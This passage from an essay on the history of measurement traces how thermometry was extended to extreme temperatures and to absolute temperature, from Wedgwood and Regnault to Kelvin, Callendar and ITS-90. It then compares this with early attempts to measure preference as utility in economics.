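Some trials were less clean. In the second, the enclosed thermometer fell to −43°F before jumping back to −40°F, because mercury can cool slightly below its freezing point before it starts to freeze. In several others, the mercury in the enclosed thermometer froze too. But Hutchins got about −40°F again when he let frozen mercury melt slowly around the bulb, and when he dipped the bulb into mercury that had frozen in the open air. Cavendish later found that one of the enclosed thermometers read about 215°F in properly boiling water. Its degrees were therefore slightly too small, and he corrected the result to −39°F.

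This still assumed that mercury contracts evenly down to its freezing point. Hutchins's alcohol thermometers read only about −30°F there, and the experiment did not show which liquid gave the correct temperature. De Luc had argued for mercury, but his mixtures of hot and cold water could not test it below the freezing point of water.

In 1837, according to NYU's slides, the French physicist Claude Pouillet used instruments that did not depend on mercury, including an air thermometer and a thermocouple. A thermocouple is a junction of two metals, in this case bismuth and copper, that produces an electric current when it is hotter or colder than the rest of the circuit. Pouillet showed that the two instruments agreed down to the temperature of a paste made with dry ice, far colder than freezing mercury. He then used the thermocouple to measure the freezing point of mercury, which he found to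 be −40.5°C (−40.9°F), and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree Celsius of that. Alcohol seemed to contract in proportion to air, at least below the freezing point of water.

### Wedgwood's clay pyrometer

At the hot end, potters described their fires as red, bright red or white. Josiah Wedgwood, who owned a large English pottery, found these words too vague for him to repeat an experiment. In *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* (1782), he points out that some people called the heat that melts copper "white", although the much hotter fire that melts cast iron was also called only "white".

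He first tried pieces of clay that changed colour as they got hotter, but people see and describe colours differently. He then tried measuring how much the clay shrank. Clay begins to shrink at a low red heat and shrinks further in a hotter fire. It stays shrunk when it cools, so a potter can take a piece out and measure it cold.

Wedgwood made each piece half an inch wide. After firing, he slid it along a tapering channel between two brass rulers, which were 0.5 inches apart at one end and 0.3 inches apart at the other, with 240 divisions in between. A piece that had shrunk to a width of w inches stopped at

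W = 1200 × (0.5 − w)

degrees Wedgwood (°W). Brass melted at 21°W, copper at 27, silver at 28, gold at 32 and cast iron at 130. His hottest furnace reached 160°W, which shrank a piece to about 0.37 inches.

Ellen Embleton of the Royal Society's library notes that Wedgwood used the device in his own factory. He could compare one firing with another without knowing how many degrees Fahrenheit made up one degree Wedgwood. But he was unhappy that the scale stood "in a detached state", as he wrote in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784).

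### The silver bridge

Mercury boils before clay starts to shrink, so there was no temperature at which Wedgwood could use both instruments. He needed something that worked in both ranges, and chose the expansion of a piece of silver. He measured it in another tapering gauge, made of clay and charcoal so that the gauge itself would expand very little. The calculation went as follows:

1. Between 50°F and the boiling point of water, 212°F, the silver moved 8 divisions, or 20.25°F per division.
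2. Between 50°F and the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600°F, it moved 27.5 divisions, or 20°F per division. He adopted 20.
3. In an oven at a low red heat, the silver stood at 66 divisions, which is 50 + 66 × 20 = 1370°F. Clay pieces in the same oven read 2¼°W.
4. In a hotter fire the silver stood at 92 divisions, or 1890°F, and the clay read 6¼°W.

Four degrees Wedgwood therefore matched 520 degrees Fahrenheit, or 130°F per degree, and any reading could be converted by

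F = 1077.5 + 130 × W.

The results were far too high. John Chaldecott, in *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)* (1975), and NYU's slides give modern values for comparison:

| Melting point of | °W | Wedgwood's °F | Modern °F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass | 21 | 3,807 | 1,706–1,913 |
| Copper | 27 | 4,587 | 1,984 |
| Silver | 28 | 4,717 | 1,763 |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | about 1,920–2,190 |

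Wedgwood had drawn a straight line through two points only four degrees apart on his own scale and extended it to the end of that scale, at over 32,000°F. Chaldecott explains why the line was wrong. Clay does not shrink in proportion to temperature, and the departure is greatest just above 1200°F, where Wedgwood probably made his comparison. Shrinkage also depends on how long the clay stays in the fire. Wedgwood had tested this and concluded that five minutes was enough, but nobody could then hold a furnace at a steady heat long enough to find out otherwise, and his comparison pieces were in the oven for hours. The silver he used for comparison also expands faster at higher temperatures.

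He was also wrong about the boiling point of mercury, which is 675°F. Correcting this error alone would have made his figures less accurate, because each degree Wedgwood would have equalled about 148°F instead of 130°F. A simpler sign that his figures were too high is that the silver piece was still solid at what he calculated to be 1890°F, although silver melts at 1763°F.

Wedgwood looked for an independent check. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace had found a way to measure the heat in an object by weighing the ice it melted. When Wedgwood tried this with a piece of clay heated in boiling water, he collected 22 grains of water the first time, 12 the second and less than three drops the third, because the water kept refreezing. Chaldecott found that the summary Wedgwood had read left out a warning that the ice must not be colder than its melting point.

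### Why the critics were right

Other experimenters soon doubted the conversion. Robert Kennedy found in 1798 that silver melted at 22°W rather than 28°W, a difference of 780°F on Wedgwood's formula. The French chemist Guyton de Morveau kept the clay pieces but cut the value of a degree to 62.5°F. Others built different instruments. Chaldecott collects their results, which for the melting point of silver include:

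| Experimenter | Date | Method | Silver melts at (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedgwood | 1782–84 | Shrinkage of clay | 4,717 |
| Guyton | 1810 | Clay with a new conversion | 1,893 |
| Daniell | 1821 | Expansion of platinum | 2,233 |
| Prinsep | 1827 | Air thermometer | 1,830 |
| Daniell | 1830 | Expansion of platinum, improved design | 1,873 |
| Pouillet | 1836 | Thermocouple calibrated against an air thermometer | 1,832 |
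| Violle | 1879 | Heat given up by a hot object | 1,749 |

None of the early critics had a well-founded instrument either. Anyone using platinum had to assume that it expands evenly up to the highest temperatures. Experimenters who measured the heat an object gives up had to assume that its specific heat was constant. Air thermometers had not yet passed Regnault's comparability test, which in any case covered only temperatures well below the melting point of silver. Chang concludes that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was "their agreement with each other".

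I think the way the instruments work can justify this, even though it sounds like settling a question of fact by majority vote.

Platinum, air and clay respond to heat through different mechanisms, so there is no particular reason for large errors in the three instruments to match. Between 1827 and 1836, air and platinum instruments gave melting points for silver within 43°F of each other. For Wedgwood's clay instrument to be right, both would have to be wrong by more than 2,800°F in the same direction, so the clay was much more likely to be wrong.

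The agreement was good evidence against 4,717°F but weaker evidence for any exact value. The three results from those years were all 67°F to 110°F too high.

### Conformity and overlap

Chang gives two conditions for extending a measure into a new range. Conformity requires the new measure to fit any meaning the concept already has in that range. Overlap requires the old and new measures to give consistent results where both work.

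Gmelin's thermometer failed the first condition, conformity, when its reading fell because the weather was getting milder. Wedgwood's clay did better, since fires that were hotter by ordinary signs generally shrank it more. But the existing meaning of "hotter" in a kiln was mostly about order. Counting each Wedgwood degree as 62.5°F preserves that order just as well as counting it as 130°F, so conformity could not decide between the two conversions.

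Overlap between two measures can do more to fix the numbers, but only in the range that both cover. Many different curves could pass through Wedgwood's two comparison points and then diverge at higher temperatures. Someone extending a measure of preference from familiar choices to unfamiliar ones would face the same difficulty.

A strict operationalist like Bridgman could reply that the clay defined a new concept, so there was nothing to connect. Chang thinks this gets the history wrong. Wedgwood and his critics could argue about whether his conversion was correct because they all assumed, from basic beliefs about what heat does, that temperature continued above the range of mercury.

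### Patching, extrapolation and mutual support

Wedgwood used silver as a patch, a third measure that joined his clay scale to the Fahrenheit scale. Chang compares the result to a bridge made of "three twisted planks". Errors in the two conversions multiply. Wedgwood got 130°F per degree of clay by multiplying 20°F per division of silver by 6.5 divisions of silver per degree of clay, so if both figures were 10% too high, the result would be 21% too high.

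Extrapolation, which Chang calls leapfrogging, requires fewer connections between measurement methods. An experimenter measures how platinum expands at ordinary temperatures and assumes it follows the same rule in a furnace. But this leaves the rule untested at furnace temperatures, and Daniell's two platinum instruments gave melting points for silver that differed by 360°F.

Chang calls mutual support "mutual grounding". It means comparing several imperfect methods in the new range without treating any of them as the standard. The critics in effect combined this with extrapolation. Each method extended a rule from lower temperatures, and comparing the results showed which extensions were plausible. Mutual grounding is the best of the three strategies when no single method is trustworthy, if the methods do not share their errors.

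### When agreement misleads

Gmelin's readings agreed with others from across Siberia, but if those also came from mercury thermometers, they could all be wrong in the same way. Different types of instrument can also share errors. Pouillet calibrated the thermocouple he used for silver against an air thermometer, and Prinsep also used an air thermometer, so their nearly identical results are weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. When Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury, his thermocouple and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree Celsius, but all of them read more than a degree below the true value of −38.8°C.

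People can also make measurements agree by adjusting the instrument. When Wedgwood ran out of his original clay, he found that clay from a neighbouring pit shrank differently. *Additional Observations on Making a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* (1786) describes how he mixed in alumina, prepared from alum, until the new pieces matched the old ones. This was a sensible way to keep the scale stable, but the match was not evidence that the old readings were right.

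Measurements sometimes agree only because errors cancel. Wedgwood was delighted that boiling water and boiling mercury gave nearly the same value for a division of his silver gauge, 20.25°F and 20°F. But he had the wrong boiling point for mercury. The correct one would have given 22.7°F, a sign that the silver was not moving evenly against the gauge.

Methods can also agree on an order that is wrong. In Chaldecott's table, every series from before 1879 that covers both metals puts gold's melting point above copper's. Copper actually melts at a temperature 36°F higher than gold, a difference too small for the early instruments to measure reliably. In the trial of his own that Wedgwood trusted most, copper had melted at 32 or 33°W, level with gold or just above it, but he published the figure of 27°W obtained with the assayer at the London Mint.

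## Absolute temperature and the arrival of theory

### Where zero might be

When Regnault published his tests in 1847, air thermometers agreed to within about 0.3°C, but physicists still disagreed about what temperature was. Their estimates of absolute zero, the point at which a body would contain no heat, differed widely.

Dalton and other followers of the Scottish chemist William Irvine took the total heat in a body to be its heat capacity C times its temperature T, counted from absolute zero. They explained the latent heat L, the heat that ice absorbs as it melts without getting warmer, by a rise in capacity:

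L = (C of water − C of ice) × T.

Melting a kilogram of ice takes as much heat as warming a kilogram of water by 79°C, and ice has about half the heat capacity of water. Irvine's theory then gives T = 79 / (1 − 0.5) = 158, which puts absolute zero at −158°C. Irvine, with the figures available to him, got −900°F. Other processes that change a body's heat capacity should have given the same zero. But according to NYU's slides, Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace's results ranged from −600°C to −14,000°C, and Dalton's from −4,000°F to −11,000°F. Chang holds that this search led to the end of Irvine's theory, according to NYU's study questions on his book.

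Other physicists thought heat was motion. In 1798 Count Rumford boiled a box of water in two and a half hours using only the friction of a cannon borer. He argued that heat could not be a material substance, because a body could supply it without limit. But physicists who thought heat was motion disagreed about what temperature was. Rumford took it to be the frequency at which particles vibrate, and his theory had no absolute zero. John Herapath (1820) made temperature proportional to the speed of the particles, and John Waterston (1843) made it proportional to their mass times the square of their speed. Doubling the particles' speed would therefore double the temperature in Herapath's theory and quadruple it in Waterston's.

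Regnault improved the thermometer without settling any of this.

### Carnot's engine and Thomson's first definition

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked alongside Regnault in Paris in 1845 and became a professor at Glasgow the next year, aged 22 (Machin, 2024, *Evolution of temperature measurement*). In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), Thomson wrote that physicists already had "as complete a practical solution of the problem as can be desired", but he found the theory unsatisfactory. Physicists could not define equal degrees as equal additions of heat, because specific heats vary. If they defined degrees by the expansion of air, the scale depended on one gas at one pressure. Thomson wanted an "absolute" scale, meaning one that did not depend on any particular substance.

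He found a basis for it in the work of Sadi Carnot, a French engineer who had analysed an ideal heat engine in 1824. The engine is a cylinder of gas or steam with a piston, and it works between a hot body and a cold one. First the gas takes in heat from the hot body and expands, pushing the piston. Then it expands further without exchanging heat, and cools to the temperature of the cold body. Next the piston compresses it while it gives out heat to the cold body, and further compression brings it back to its starting temperature. Every step is reversible, so the engine can also run backwards, using work to move heat from cold to hot. Carnot showed that the work such an engine gets from a unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures. If one reversible engine got more work than another between the same temperatures, it could drive the other backwards and produce work from nothing.

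Thomson's 1848 definition sets the size of a degree so that a unit of heat descending through an ideal engine from T to T − 1 yields the same work whatever T is. William Steele, who did the calculations for him, set the new scale to match the air thermometer at 0 and 100. An air thermometer reading of 20°C corresponded to 22.2 on the new scale, and 200°C to 180.4. The air thermometer's −273°C, where the volume of air would shrink to nothing, was infinitely far down the new scale.

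The definition relied on Carnot's mistaken assumption that all the heat entering an engine leaves it at a lower temperature, just as all the water entering a waterwheel leaves at the bottom. James Joule, a physicist from Manchester, argued that an engine converts some of the heat into work. In 1848 Thomson considered this conversion "probably impossible", but by 1851 he had accepted it.

### The second definition

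If an engine converts some of its heat into work, it gives out less heat than it takes in, and the ratio of the two amounts can define temperature. Joule and Thomson's *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* (1854) adopts this definition:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂,

where Q₁ is the heat that an ideal engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂.

Suppose an ideal engine takes in 1,000 joules at the boiling point of water and gives out 732 joules at the melting point of ice. It has turned the other 268 joules into work. Boiling water is then 1000/732 = 1.366 times as hot as melting ice. If people also decide to put 100 degrees between the two, then melting ice is at

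100 × 732/268 ≈ 273 degrees,

and boiling water is at 373. If the engine instead took in 1,000 joules from a furnace and gave out 500 to the ice, the furnace would be at 546 degrees, or 273°C.

Absolute temperature gave scientists a ratio scale, whereas Celsius is only an interval scale. Water at 60°C is about 10% hotter than water at 30°C, since 333 K / 303 K = 1.10.

Joule and Thomson chose this definition on practical as well as theoretical grounds. The 1848 scale was just as independent of any particular substance, and equal steps on it correspond to equal ratios on the 1854 scale. They noted that any function of the quantity they were using would also have given an absolute scale. They preferred this definition because it nearly matched the air thermometer, and they kept 100 degrees between freezing and boiling to keep a link with existing practice. They thought it would eventually be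 better to fix the degree by assigning a number to a single temperature, such as that of melting ice.

### From the ideal engine to a real gas

Nobody could use either definition directly, because Carnot's engine is impossible to build. It must have no friction, and heat must flow in it only between bodies at the same temperature, but real heat flows only between bodies at different temperatures.

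For the first definition, Thomson replaced the engine with a calculation using Regnault's measurements of steam. He needed the latent heat of a given volume of steam, but Regnault had so far published only the latent heat of a given weight. Thomson therefore estimated the density of steam from the gas laws and warned that this might be very inaccurate near 230°C. By 1854 he and Joule could reverse the calculation, using the new theory to infer that steam at 100°C was about 3% denser than Thomson had assumed.

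For the second definition they used a gas thermometer. The reasoning starts from an ideal gas, whose pressure times its volume is exactly proportional to the air-thermometer temperature t, counted from −273°C:

1. When the gas expands at constant temperature from volume v₀ to v₁, it does work proportional to t × log(v₁/v₀).
2. Suppose that all the heat it absorbs as it expands becomes work. Then the heat is also proportional to t × log(v₁/v₀).
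3. In Carnot's engine, the volume changes by the same ratio when the gas takes in heat as when it gives out heat. The logarithms cancel, leaving Q₁/Q₂ = t₁/t₂.

An ideal gas thermometer would therefore show absolute temperature exactly. The assumption in step 2 is known as Mayer's hypothesis, after the German physician Julius Robert Mayer. Real gases might not satisfy it, because some of the heat might go into changing the gas itself. In that case a gas could cool as it expanded with no heat coming in.

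Joule had looked for this cooling in the 1840s by letting compressed air rush from one copper vessel into an empty one under water, but he found no change in temperature. He and Thomson later calculated that the vessels and water would have cooled by only about 0.003°C, because they weighed much more than the air. In their new experiment they forced gas steadily through a porous plug and measured its temperature on both sides, which made the test hundreds of times more sensitive. Air cooled by about 0.26°C for each atmosphere of pressure it lost.

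They combined this figure with Regnault's measurements of how air expands and compresses, and calculated how far his standard air thermometer departed from the absolute scale:

| Absolute scale, degrees above freezing | Air thermometer (°C) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20.03 |
| 40 | 40.04 |
| 60 | 60.04 |
| 80 | 80.02 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 199.82 |
| 300 | 299.59 |

The corrections were a few hundredths of a degree between 0°C and 100°C, and about 0.4°C at 300°C. The correction at 300°C was less certain, because the cooling measurements behind the formula were made at about 17°C. Joule and Thomson were less accurate about the melting point of ice, which they put at about 273.7 degrees, with an uncertainty of two or three tenths, compared with the modern figure of 273.15.

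### Callendar's repeated correction

To correct the air thermometer, Joule and Thomson had used temperatures measured with ordinary thermometers, which they could trust only as far as those thermometers agreed with the absolute scale. In 1887 the British physicist Hugh Callendar developed a method that makes the circle explicit, and NYU's slides set it out following Chang. He wrote the law for a real gas as

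pv = (1 − φ)RT,

where R is a constant and φ is a small number showing how far the gas departs from an ideal one. The porous-plug results for air gave

φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³,

where p₀ is atmospheric pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. The formula needs T, which is what the experimenter is trying to find. Callendar's way round this was to start with the air thermometer's reading in place of T.

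Take an air thermometer kept at atmospheric pressure that reads 299.80°C, and let melting ice be at exactly 273 to keep the numbers simple:

1. The uncorrected temperature is 273 + 299.80 = 572.80.
2. Putting 572.80 into the formula gives φ ≈ 0.000127.
3. Using this φ in the gas law, for the same volume of gas, gives a corrected temperature of 573.00, about 0.2 degrees higher.
4. Putting the corrected temperature back into the formula changes the answer by less than 0.0001 degrees. Another round changes it by less than a ten-millionth of a degree.

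This is circular but harmless, because φ is tiny and a small error in T barely changes it. Each round of correction multiplies the remaining error by about 3φ, or 0.0004. If φ had been large and had changed steeply enough with temperature to make this factor greater than 1, each round would have made the answer worse.

The corrections can still converge on a wrong value if the formula for φ is wrong, since its numbers also came from thermometer readings. Chang therefore thinks one small correction, like Joule and Thomson's, was not enough in principle, and that experimenters need to show that the corrections shrink for each gas and that different gases lead to the same temperature. He adds that no step could be completely justified on its own, and that none needs to be as long as each stage improves on the last.

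One can check whether the gases converged by comparing the values they give for the absolute temperature of melting ice. A calculation from around 1900 gave these:

| Gas | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 273.08 | 272.8 |
| Nitrogen | 273.13 | 273.2 |
| Air | 272.43 | 273.27 |
| Carbon dioxide | 268.47 | 274.83 or 273.48 |

The two corrected values for carbon dioxide come from different measurements of its cooling. The correction brought the values for air and carbon dioxide closer to the modern value but moved the value for hydrogen slightly further from it, because the cooling measurements were still rough. Between 1903 and 1908, physicists using better data from several gases got values from 273.1 to 273.2.

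### The scale in use today

Even a corrected gas thermometer is too slow and bulky for most work. Machin says a modern one at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which finds the temperature of argon from the speed of sound in it, can take a week to measure a single temperature. Callendar's other contribution was a practical substitute that used a platinum wire, whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. Chemistry World's *Callendar’s platinum thermometer* reports that a committee had rejected an earlier resistance thermometer by Charles William Siemens as too unreliable. Callendar checked his against a gas thermometer, and by 1897 he was confident enough to propose platinum as a standard.

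The first International Temperature Scale, adopted in 1927, combined the two instruments. Physicists used gas thermometers to find the temperatures of a set of fixed points, and everyone else used those points to calibrate platinum thermometers. Revised scales followed in 1948, 1968 and 1990. The fixed points of the current one, ITS-90, include:

| Fixed point | Assigned temperature (K) | In °C | Uncertainty in absolute temperature (K) |
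|---|---|---|---|
| Triple point of neon | 24.5561 | −248.5939 | 0.0005 |
| Triple point of mercury | 234.3156 | −38.8344 | 0.0015 |
| Triple point of water | 273.16 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Freezing point of tin | 505.078 | 231.928 | 0.005 |
| Freezing point of zinc | 692.677 | 419.527 | 0.013 |
| Freezing point of silver | 1234.93 | 961.78 | 0.04 |
| Freezing point of copper | 1357.77 | 1084.62 | 0.06 |

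A triple point is the temperature at which the solid, liquid and vapour of a substance exist together. The boiling point of water is no longer a fixed point, and on ITS-90 it is about 99.97°C under standard pressure.

Between the fixed points, ITS-90 relies on interpolation formulas. To calibrate a platinum thermometer from 0°C to the freezing point of zinc, a laboratory measures its resistance at the triple point of water and at the freezing points of tin and zinc. It divides the other resistances by the one at the triple point to get a ratio, W. The scale supplies a standard curve of W against temperature, and the laboratory assumes that its own wire departs from the curve by

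a(W − 1) + b(W − 1)².

The tin and zinc readings determine a and b. After that, the laboratory can convert any resistance in the range into a temperature.

The assigned temperatures are exact by agreement, but they may be slightly wrong as estimates of absolute temperature. Machin puts the largest gap between ITS-90 and absolute temperature at around 0.01°C for low and moderate temperatures.

The definition of the kelvin has also changed. In 1954 an international agreement set the triple point of water at 273.16 K, a single-point definition of the kind Joule and Thomson had expected a century earlier. Since May 2019 the definition has instead set the Boltzmann constant, k, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so physicists now have to measure the triple point. The constant links temperature to the energy of particles. In a gas of single atoms, for example, the average energy of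 motion per atom is (3/2)kT.

In 2014, thermometry experts had set conditions for this change (quoted in workshop slides from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures; BIPM, 2026). The uncertainty in k had to be below one part in a million, and at least two fundamentally different methods had to contribute results, each good to within three parts in a million. One method uses the speed of sound in a gas, and another uses the electrical noise that heat produces in a resistor. As with the early furnace thermometers, the point of using different methods was to avoid relying on measurements that shared an error.

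Metrologists now look for errors in ITS-90 with the instruments they built to measure k. Gavioso et al. (2026) describe an international blind comparison of thermometers that laboratories calibrate with different gas methods between 4 K and 300 K. The Consultative Committee for Thermometry's *Criteria for the establishment of a new International Temperature Scale* (2026), a draft recommendation, again calls for at least two fundamentally different methods before a new scale replaces ITS-90. According to the draft, accurate measurements above 400 K (127°C) are still scarce.

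### Whether physics or iteration justifies the scale

A physicist might object that this history is irrelevant because thermodynamics justifies the temperature scale. Rudnyi (2025) argues in *The Problem of Coordination* that once a theory is established, it determines what temperature is, and therefore what counts as measuring it. Rudnyi, who worked for many years in classical thermodynamics, accepts that the theory developed iteratively, but he is not convinced by Chang's arguments that physics could have developed differently.

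Chang responds, in Granados Mateo's summary, by asking what justified the appeal to ideal-gas theory before either the theory or the measurements were secure. Thomson's work supports Chang here. Thomson used Regnault's readings in both the 1848 calculation and the 1854 corrections, although he changed his mind in between about whether heat is conserved.

Rudnyi is right that theory now justifies the temperature scale. A metrologist who corrects a gas thermometer can appeal to thermodynamics without knowing anything about Regnault. Regnault's air thermometers might all have shared the same error, which he could not have detected by testing their comparability. Joule and Thomson could use theory to estimate that error, and it turned out to be small. Chang's answer explains how physicists came to be entitled to trust the theory, which is compatible with Rudnyi's point.

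Chang also makes a more doubtful claim, that the real values of an abstract quantity "only come into being as a result of a successful operationalization", that is, once people have tied the concept to a procedure that works. Measurements of sound in a gas and of noise in a resistor give the same value of k to within a few parts in a million. By Isaac's argument from converging methods, both respond to something that was there before anyone measured it. People did decide which function of it to call temperature, and Thomson's two definitions show that they had a real choice. He and Joule chose by looking at the thermometers already in use.

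## Measuring preference as utility in economics

Physicists had reliable thermometers before they had a satisfactory theory of heat, but economists had an exact theory of how to measure preference by 1944, before most of the experiments were done. The theory shows how a person's choices can determine a number for each outcome, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes the person likes better.

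### From pleasure to rankings

The English economist William Stanley Jevons built his *Theory of Political Economy* (1871) on quantities of pleasure and pain. An anonymous reviewer, quoted in *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019), objected that Jevons had not shown how to measure them. Anyone can tell that one pleasure is greater than another, but Jevons's mathematics required saying, for example, that a beefsteak gives 1.25 times as much pleasure as a glass of beer. The reviewer could not see what that would mean.

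Economists had a practical reason to want to measure utility. Francis Edgeworth held that a just tax takes the same amount of utility from everyone, so a government would need to know how much an extra pound or dollar is worth to rich and poor people. Irving Fisher at Yale and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch tried to find out. Dimand (2023) explains in *Irving Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility* that they looked for a class of goods whose extra utility did not depend on how much the consumer had of anything else, but never found one.

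In 1892, Fisher published a thought experiment about measuring utility. Suppose a consumer values her 100th loaf of bread as much as a small extra amount of oil, and her 150th loaf as much as half that amount. If half the oil gives half the utility, the 100th loaf is worth twice as much to her as the 150th. Lenfant, in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, points out that the ratio might have been different if she had started with less oil, and that Fisher had to assume it would not be. De Luc similarly had to assume that water's specific heat was constant.

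Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist, proposed doing without the quantities by starting from preferences and treating utility as a mathematical summary of them. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, an economist can give the three drinks the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 0 and −8, because only the ranking matters. This view is called ordinalism. In the 1930s John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on it, using the rate at which a person would swap one good for another instead of the utility of each. Rankings were enough to explain what people buy, but economists could not use them to answer the question about taxes.

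Pareto sometimes went beyond rankings and supposed that people can also compare changes, for example by judging that getting tea instead of coffee is a bigger improvement than getting coffee instead of milk. In 1936 Franz Alt showed which axioms about such comparisons would give utility an interval scale. But a person who picks tea does not reveal how much more they like it than coffee, so economists had no obvious way to observe these comparisons in ordinary choices.

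### Utilities from gambles

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern avoided this problem by letting people choose between gambles. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had a similar idea in 1926.

Suppose someone prefers a month in Italy (A) to a weekend at the coast (B), and the weekend to staying at home (C). The experimenter can set the utility of A at 1 and that of C at 0. She then offers a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. If p is very low the person takes the weekend, and if it is very high he takes the gamble. Suppose he is indifferent when p is 70%. Then

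u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7.

If the experimenter had assigned 50 to A and 10 to C, B would have been 38, which is still seven tenths of the way from C to A. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so this is an interval scale.

The method works only if the person's preferences are orderly enough. A textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the conditions in a modern form, which in plain words are:

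- Completeness: faced with any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if he ranks B between A and C, some gamble on A and C is better than B and another is worse.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A.
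- Reduction: only the final chances of each outcome matter, and not how many stages the gamble has.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem, which states that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that he always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Any two utility functions that represent the same preferences in this way differ only in their zero point and unit.

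A gamble with a 50% chance of the weekend (B) and a 50% chance of staying at home (C) shows roughly why. By continuity, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B, here the one with a 70% chance of A. By independence, the experimenter can substitute that gamble for B. The result is then equivalent, by reduction, to a single gamble with a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of C. She can treat every gamble this way, and the person prefers whichever gives the higher chance of A.

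In the terms used for thermometers, the choices are what the experimenter observes, and the expected utility formula is the assumed law that connects them to utility. She can partly test this law. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, gives an example based on a 1948 proposal by the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage:

1. A person is indifferent between $600 for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of $1,000 and otherwise $500. If $500 has utility 0 and $1,000 has utility 1, then $600 has utility 0.6.
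2. He is also indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 20% chance of $10,000, otherwise $500. This gives $10,000 a utility of 5.
3. He should therefore be indifferent between $600 for certain and a 12% chance of $10,000, otherwise $500, because 0.12 × 5 = 0.6.

If he isn't, he does not maximise expected utility.

Even when a person passes, his utility scale applies only to him. If a policy raises Peter's utility by 2 and lowers Paul's by 3, the total falls by 1. But the theory also allows an economist to multiply all of Peter's utilities by 10, and then the total rises by 17, so Edgeworth's tax question remained unanswered.

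Economists also disagreed about whether utility numbers measured anything in a person's mind. By the mid-1950s most of those involved treated them as a tool for predicting choices. According to Lenfant's review of Moscati's history, Robert Strotz wrote that measurement "is always invented and never discovered", and Daniel Ellsberg adopted a definition much like Bridgman's, in which a thing is whatever a particular operation measures. Friedman held that people choose as if they were maximising expected utility, whatever goes on in their heads.

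### The comparison with heat

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern compared economics with the early study of heat. Critics had said that mathematics was useless in economics because nobody could measure the most important factors. They replied that economics already had exact prices and interest rates, so its prospects for measurement were better than those for heat had once been. They wrote that precise measurements of heat and temperature were "the outcome and not the antecedents of the mathematical theory". Discussing utility, they added that people could at first say only that one body felt warmer than another, and that nobody could have foreseen that heat would need two numbers, a quantity of heat and a temperature.

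This is right about absolute temperature, which Thomson could not have defined without Carnot's theory. But it leaves out Regnault, whose air thermometers agreed closely with one another before there was an accepted theory. Nobody had done the equivalent for preference, so in 1944 economists did not know whether two reasonable ways of finding out what a person prefers would give the same answer.

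### Poker dice and nonsense syllables

At Harvard in 1949, Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, ran the first experiment based on the new theory, which they published in 1951. Their participants were ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Each received a dollar per session to gamble with.

The experimenters showed players a hand of poker dice and a prize, and told them the odds of beating the hand. A player could refuse the bet, or roll five dice and win the prize if he beat the hand but lose 5¢ if he didn't. The experimenters varied the prize until they found the amount at which a player accepted the bet half the time, and counted him as indifferent at that amount. They took this definition of indifference from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who had noticed that people comparing two similar lights do not always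 call the same one brighter.

Mosteller and Nogee gave refusing the bet a utility of 0 and losing 5¢ a utility of −1. If the player wins with probability p, indifference means that

p × u(prize) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(prize) = (1 − p)/p.

A hand that players beat about one time in three therefore shows which prize has a utility of 2 for each player. Someone whose utility was proportional to money would need a prize of 10¢, and a more cautious player would need more. Seven hands gave seven points on each player's utility curve.

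They obtained curves for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to avoid risk, while the guardsmen tended to seek it. The experimenters then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets involving two hands. They wrote that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped" but generally went in the right direction. They concluded that it was feasible to measure utility experimentally, and that the idea that people maximise expected utility was "not unreasonable".

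Their method assumed that players accepted the stated odds. Psychologists were already finding that gamblers overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's students, pointed out in 1953 that this was a serious problem for the utility curves. If a player's subjective probabilities differ from the stated odds, each choice depends on both those probabilities and the player's utilities, and the experimenter cannot work out one without knowing the other.

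The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel found a way out at Stanford in 1954. They needed an event that people really treated as having a 50% chance. A coin would not do, because in trials their participants often preferred to bet on heads. They made dice with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, and found that participants did not care which syllable they won on. With equal chances the probabilities cancel, and someone who is indifferent between a gamble on x or y and a gamble on z or w must have

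u(x) + u(y) = u(z) + u(w).

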